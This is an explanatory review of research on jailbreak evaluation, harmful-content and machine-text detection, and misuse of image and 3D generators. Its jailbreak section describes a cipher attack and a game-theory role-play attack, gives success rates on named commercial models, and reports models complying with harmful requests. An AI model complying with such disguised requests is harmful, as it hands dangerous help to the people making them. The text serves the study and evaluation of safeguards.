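*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, including He, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers on jailbreaks and found no agreed way to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Some researchers had people judge the answers, while others searched for phrases such as "I am sorry", asked a chatbot for a verdict, or used a classifier. The paper collected the automatic methods in one software package and compared 20 automatic judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers. The judges' accuracy ranged from 42% to 90%.

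Searching for refusal phrases took little computation but was often badly wrong. In one set, people considered about 58% of the answers harmful, but several of the phrase-matching judges would have counted nearly all the answers as successful attacks. An answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing useful. Other judges were too lenient. Liu and colleagues took their judging method from Qi and colleagues, and the version that Ran and colleagues tested missed 25% to 31% of the harmful answers. A vote among five judges was less accurate than the best single judge on both sets.

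More recent judges are more accurate. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how many the answer deals with, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. HarmBench, the judge used in the NDSS paper, matched the human labels 88.3% of the time on the first set.

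Designers tend to report more flattering figures for their own judges. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 97.3% accuracy for their judge on a set of answers they built. When Mu tested JailMeter and JADES on that set, JADES did better. Mu ran both on the same underlying language model, which may suit JailMeter less well than the model its designers chose. JADES also had an advantage on the other set, because its own designers built it.

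An error rate of around 12% can't explain a rise from 2% to 88%. Gong and colleagues also compared the HarmBench classifier with human judges on the three unmodified models. The two agreed on Llama, but the human judges' rates were higher for Beaver (44% against 40%) and Mistral (76% against 64%), so the classifier, if anything, undercounted harmful responses. A change of judge could produce differences of a few points between attacks or defences.

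### Jailbreaks on other kinds of model

Jailbreaks are even harder to judge, because a disguised request can produce a strange answer. In *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025), another paper from He's group, Sun, Zhang and colleagues used three judges on every attack they tested. One older attack, which puts requests into a cipher, had an attack success rate of 2%, 4% or 99% on Llama 3.1, depending on the judge. The model's replies were often gibberish, and the third judge sometimes classed gibberish as unsafe.

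Their own attack places a harmful request inside a game-theory scenario that gives the model's character a reason to comply. On one standard set of harmful requests, its ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 58% and 77%, again depending on the judge. It was at least 87% on the other six models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. Xinlei He's group has also tested jailbreaks on 13 small language models, on models that accept images (FC-Attack) and on models that accept audio (JALMBench).

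Newer models have superseded all the commercial ones in the game-theory study, so its success rates apply to an earlier generation. How the attacks failed may be more informative. When the first two judges agreed that an attack on Claude had failed, it was nearly always because Claude had refused. The other models more often complied but gave too little detail for the attack to count as a success. A more capable model with the same safety training might have given enough detail.

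## Detecting harmful and machine-made content, and measuring its spread

Online platforms have to decide whether millions of posts are harmful, much as a jailbreak judge decides whether a single answer is. A detector that works well on one kind of post may work badly on another. Xinlei He and his co-authors have tested detectors for toxic language and machine-generated text, and have used detectors to estimate how much of this material people produce and publish.

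### Toxic posts

The usual way to detect toxic posts is to train a classifier on thousands of human-labelled examples. Labelling is expensive, and new insults keep appearing. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues tried a cheaper method, prompt learning, which adapts a general language model without changing its parameters.

A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers. Prompt learning puts a few extra lists, called a prefix, in front of the post. The model processes both together and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the post is toxic. Training compares this output with the human label and adjusts the prefix to make the right answer more likely. Formally, training finds the prefix φ that minimises the error L(f(x, φ, θ), y), where x is the post, y its label and θ the model's parameters, which never change. After 2,000 steps the prefix works like an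 instruction, though it doesn't correspond to any real words. To give the model a different task, a platform only has to swap the prefix.

He and colleagues tested this on five models from the GPT-2 and T5 families, using eight datasets and three tasks. On toxicity classification, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.805, compared with 0.690 for Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. Each prefix had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on. The definition of toxicity varied between datasets, but Perspective applied a single definition to all of them.

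The advantage mostly disappeared when a prefix trained on one dataset was used to classify posts from another, with F1 scores ranging from 0.297 to 0.733. The datasets held equal numbers of toxic and harmless posts, so labelling every post toxic would score 0.67, and only three of the twenty combinations beat that. Adding 500 labelled posts from the target dataset raised one T5 model's average F1 score across four datasets to 0.760, slightly better than Perspective's 0.737.

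The second task was to find the toxic words within a post. The model rewrites the post without them, and a program compares the two versions to identify them. This method scored 0.643, negligibly higher than the 0.640 of the best conventional method, but training took 14 minutes instead of 56.

In the third task, the model rewrote toxic posts to make them civil. On the larger of two datasets, this cut the average toxicity score from 0.775 to 0.213, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival system, DetoxBART, cut it to 0.180 but kept less of the original meaning. Of the 2,388 rewritten posts, 88 were still highly toxic, including 52 that the model had copied unchanged. Perspective supplied the toxicity scores, so its mistakes affect these results.

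The researchers examined 20 posts that a prefix had misclassified and attributed half of these apparent errors to the human labels. The other posts included slurs with altered spelling and hostile posts with no offensive words.

The researchers tested small models because they lacked the hardware for models with billions of parameters. They also asked each model in plain English whether a post was rude or disrespectful. Four of the five averaged below 0.17, and the fifth reached 0.630. These results are weak evidence about current language models, which developers train to follow such instructions. Chiu and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that even GPT-3, released in 2020, could identify racist or sexist text with up to 85% accuracy from a written prompt and a few examples. A platform could ask a current model to moderate posts without training anything, so the main advantage of a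 learned prefix is probably that a small model is cheaper to run on billions of posts. A general moderation tool can still miss some harmful content, as OpenAI's service did with harmful requests in the fine-tuning tests.

### Machine-generated text

A toxic post usually contains something offensive, but machine-generated text may look perfectly ordinary. Detectors for it come in two main kinds. Metric-based detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable it is. A common measure is the average log-probability of the words:

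score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually scores higher on likelihood than human writing. Model-based detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text.

*MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 detectors on essays, stories and news articles written by humans and by six language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. A classifier trained on the same kind of text did best, with an F1 score of at least 0.950 for every combination of model and type of text. On ChatGPT essays it scored 0.993, while the simpler log-probability method scored 0.968. The log-probability method needs far less training data, because it only has to find a dividing line between human and machine scores. With ten examples, it reached 0.967 on essays from one model, close to its score with the full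 training set.

That dividing line varies with the kind of writing. When He and colleagues set it using news articles and applied it to stories, the F1 score was only 0.335. Ready-made classifiers also became outdated quickly. One that OpenAI had built to recognise GPT-2 scored 0.009 on Claude's essays, missing nearly all of them. Rewriting machine-generated text weakened many of the detectors, some badly.

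In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how detectors handle unfamiliar text. They collected 749,000 academic and encyclopedia texts, some written by people and others polished by five language models. Their best classifier scored above 0.98 on familiar subjects and models, but the trained classifiers did worse on text from a model they hadn't seen. Adding a few labelled examples from the new source improved detection by 13.2% on average. Using an independent benchmark, *M4GT-Bench*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) similarly found that good detection usually requires training data from the same subject area and the same generators.

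This is a serious problem for a university or publisher, which seldom knows what model a writer may have used. It also makes published scores hard to compare, because they depend so much on the test data. MGTBench was meant to provide a common test, but three years later *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still described evaluations as fragmented across datasets, attacks and measures.

### Naming the generator

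Attribution means identifying which model wrote a text. It is harder than detection because several models may produce equally predictable text. In the academic study, metric-based detectors did little better than guessing, while the best classifier scored between 0.815 and 0.888, depending on the subject.

Updating a classifier to cover a new model is difficult. Training it only on the new model's text makes it worse at recognizing text from older models, and its owner may no longer have the old texts. Liu and colleagues tried several remedies, and the best brought the F1 score to about 0.66, compared with 0.84 for training on all the data at once.

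RidgeFT, which Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When New Generators Arrive*, avoids this by keeping summaries instead of texts. Sun and colleagues train an encoder on the first set of generators and then freeze it. The system turns each text into a list of features, z. For each generator it stores the number of texts, the sum of their features and the sum of the products zzᵀ, which records how the features vary together. When a new model comes out, the system computes the same sums for its texts and recalculates the classifier in one step:

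W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

Here A combines the stored products and B combines the stored feature sums, with weights that stop generators with many examples from dominating. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. The calculation does not need the old texts. The summaries for six classes take up 46 to 782 megabytes, depending on how much the owner compresses them.

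In tests on human writing and five language models, with one model added later, RidgeFT scored 0.886 overall, 0.902 on the original classes and 0.804 on the new one. Most of the improvement on the earlier study's 0.66 probably comes from differences in how the teams trained their detectors, since iCaRL, one of the older remedies, also rose from about 0.66 to 0.85 between the two studies with the same type of encoder. RidgeFT's lead of 0.037 over the strongest competing method in its own tests is a fairer measure of progress. Its lead on the newly added model was larger, at 0.107.

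Sun and colleagues expect the frozen encoder to become less useful as new models diverge from the original ones, and rewriting can still weaken it. They recommend using attribution only as supporting evidence in serious cases. A mistaken result could lead a university to accuse an honest student, or an investigator to blame the wrong company's model.

*Generated Graph Detection* (2023), which He co-wrote, extends the detection problem to networks that a generative model has invented.

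### Unsafe pictures and hateful memes

Other papers He co-wrote measure what generators produce and what people share. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested four image generators on four collections of prompts. It classified unsafe images as sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Across all models and prompts, 14.56% of the images were unsafe.

That figure depends heavily on the prompts, and a larger share of harmful prompts would presumably have raised it. It also depends on the definition of "unsafe", since many people wouldn't consider a political image unsafe. It is better evidence that the generators' safeguards let a lot through than an estimate of what ordinary users would get. Koltermann (2023) reported in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?* that Yiting Qu, the first author, also developed a filter to prevent such images.

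Hateful memes are hard to track because people keep combining them with new symbols. A filter that recognises one antisemitic cartoon may miss a version that adds a national flag or a politician's face. *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2022) traces these variants with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP gives a picture and a matching text similar embeddings, so researchers can compare the two directly.

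Adding two embeddings can also combine their meanings. The sum of the embeddings of a flag and a hateful cartoon should be close to the embedding of a picture that combines them, so researchers can search a large collection for the images nearest to that sum. They can do the same with the name of a country or a group of people, which helps identify a meme's targets. The method finds images that look like combinations, but similarity alone can't prove that someone made one meme from another.

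### AI-generated text on social media

The largest of these measurements covers about 2.4 million posts from the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora and the discussion site Reddit. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first compared 14 detectors on human writing and text from 12 language models. They then ran the best detector, which was 97.9% accurate, on posts from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit).

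On Medium, the share of posts that the detector attributed to AI rose from 1.77% to 37.03%. Quora's share rose from 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% in August 2023, then fell to about 19.79% by the autumn of 2024. Reddit's share rose only from 1.31% to 2.45%. The sharp increases on Medium and Quora began in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the flagged posts must be human, because every detector makes mistakes. Suppose that the detector catches all AI text but also flags a fraction *f* of human posts. The true AI share is then:

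true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

Sun and colleagues report values of *f* for each platform, which give the following estimates.

| Platform and date | Flagged as AI | False-positive rate | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, October 2024 | 37.03% | 1.82% | 35.9% |
| Quora, August 2023 | 38.95% | 1.36% | 38.1% |
| Quora, autumn 2024 | 19.79% | 1.36% | 18.7% |
| Reddit, July 2024 | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% |

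The correction barely changes the figures for Medium and Quora, but it removes more than two-thirds of Reddit's AI share. Out of 10,000 Reddit comments, the detector would flag 245, and about 169 of those would be false alarms. The reported false-positive rate of 1.70% may be too high, because before ChatGPT came out, when nearly all Reddit comments were presumably human, the detector flagged only about 1.3% of them. Using 1.3% instead would put Reddit's AI share at about 1.2%.

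The detector may also miss some AI text. If it missed 5%, the estimate for Medium would rise from 35.9% to 37.8%. Its training examples of AI text included human posts that a language model had polished, so a flagged article may contain a person's own ideas and much of their wording.

On Medium, articles classified as human-written received an average of 128 likes, compared with 69 for those classified as AI-generated. The gap remained when the researchers compared authors with similar numbers of followers. Among authors with up to 1,000 followers, an average of 54% of articles were AI-generated. But the researchers included only authors with at least one article already flagged as AI, so the figure doesn't describe authors with few followers in general.

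Other teams also estimated a rise, though in different kinds of writing. Hanley and Durumeric found a growing share of synthetic articles on news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Zeyan Liu's team estimated that 26.1% of papers on the preprint server arXiv used ChatGPT-generated content by December 2023. All of these figures are at least two years old, so they don't reliably show how much AI text people publish now.

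### Harmful shapes from photographs

Image-to-3D models turn a photograph into a digital shape. In a 2026 study of their misuse, Liu and colleagues tested four open models and two commercial ones on pictures of objects that could cause injury, serve as parts or templates for illegal devices, or pass for real weapons. They used 114 original pictures and added 943 altered copies to test whether the models needed a clear, standard photograph.

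Two AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each shape kept the original object's harmful features. A score of 3 meant the overall shape was right but the fine details were not. The models averaged between 2.86 and 3.36 on the original pictures. Human ratings of 240 shapes agreed moderately with the AI ratings. The commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. The inputs included some toy and science-fiction guns, which a service might reasonably allow, but these can't account for such a low figure.

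Ordinary image filters did little better, because they mainly target things like nudity. The best of the four recognised 27.3% of the harmful pictures. A classifier the researchers trained for this task recognised 87%, but it also flagged 7.4% of harmless lookalikes, such as toy guns. Filters that checked the finished shape did worse on lookalikes, and the best one overall wrongly flagged about a third of them.

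Liu and colleagues also retrained some models to produce a plain cube when given a dangerous object. This worked reasonably well on one type of model, but on another it either had no effect or damaged harmless shapes.

In the combined defence, the retrained model caused most of the wrongly blocked requests. The input filter alone let through about 30% of harmful requests and blocked about 4% of harmless ones. Adding the retrained model cut the share of harmful requests let through to below 5%, but raised the share of harmless requests blocked to about 11%. Adding the output filter then cut the share of harmful requests let through to under 1%. Without the retrained model, the two filters together let through about 6% of harmful requests.

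Blocking 11% of harmless requests matters more when harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, the full system would stop at least 99 of them but also block about 1,090 harmless ones, or about 11 for every harmful request it stopped.
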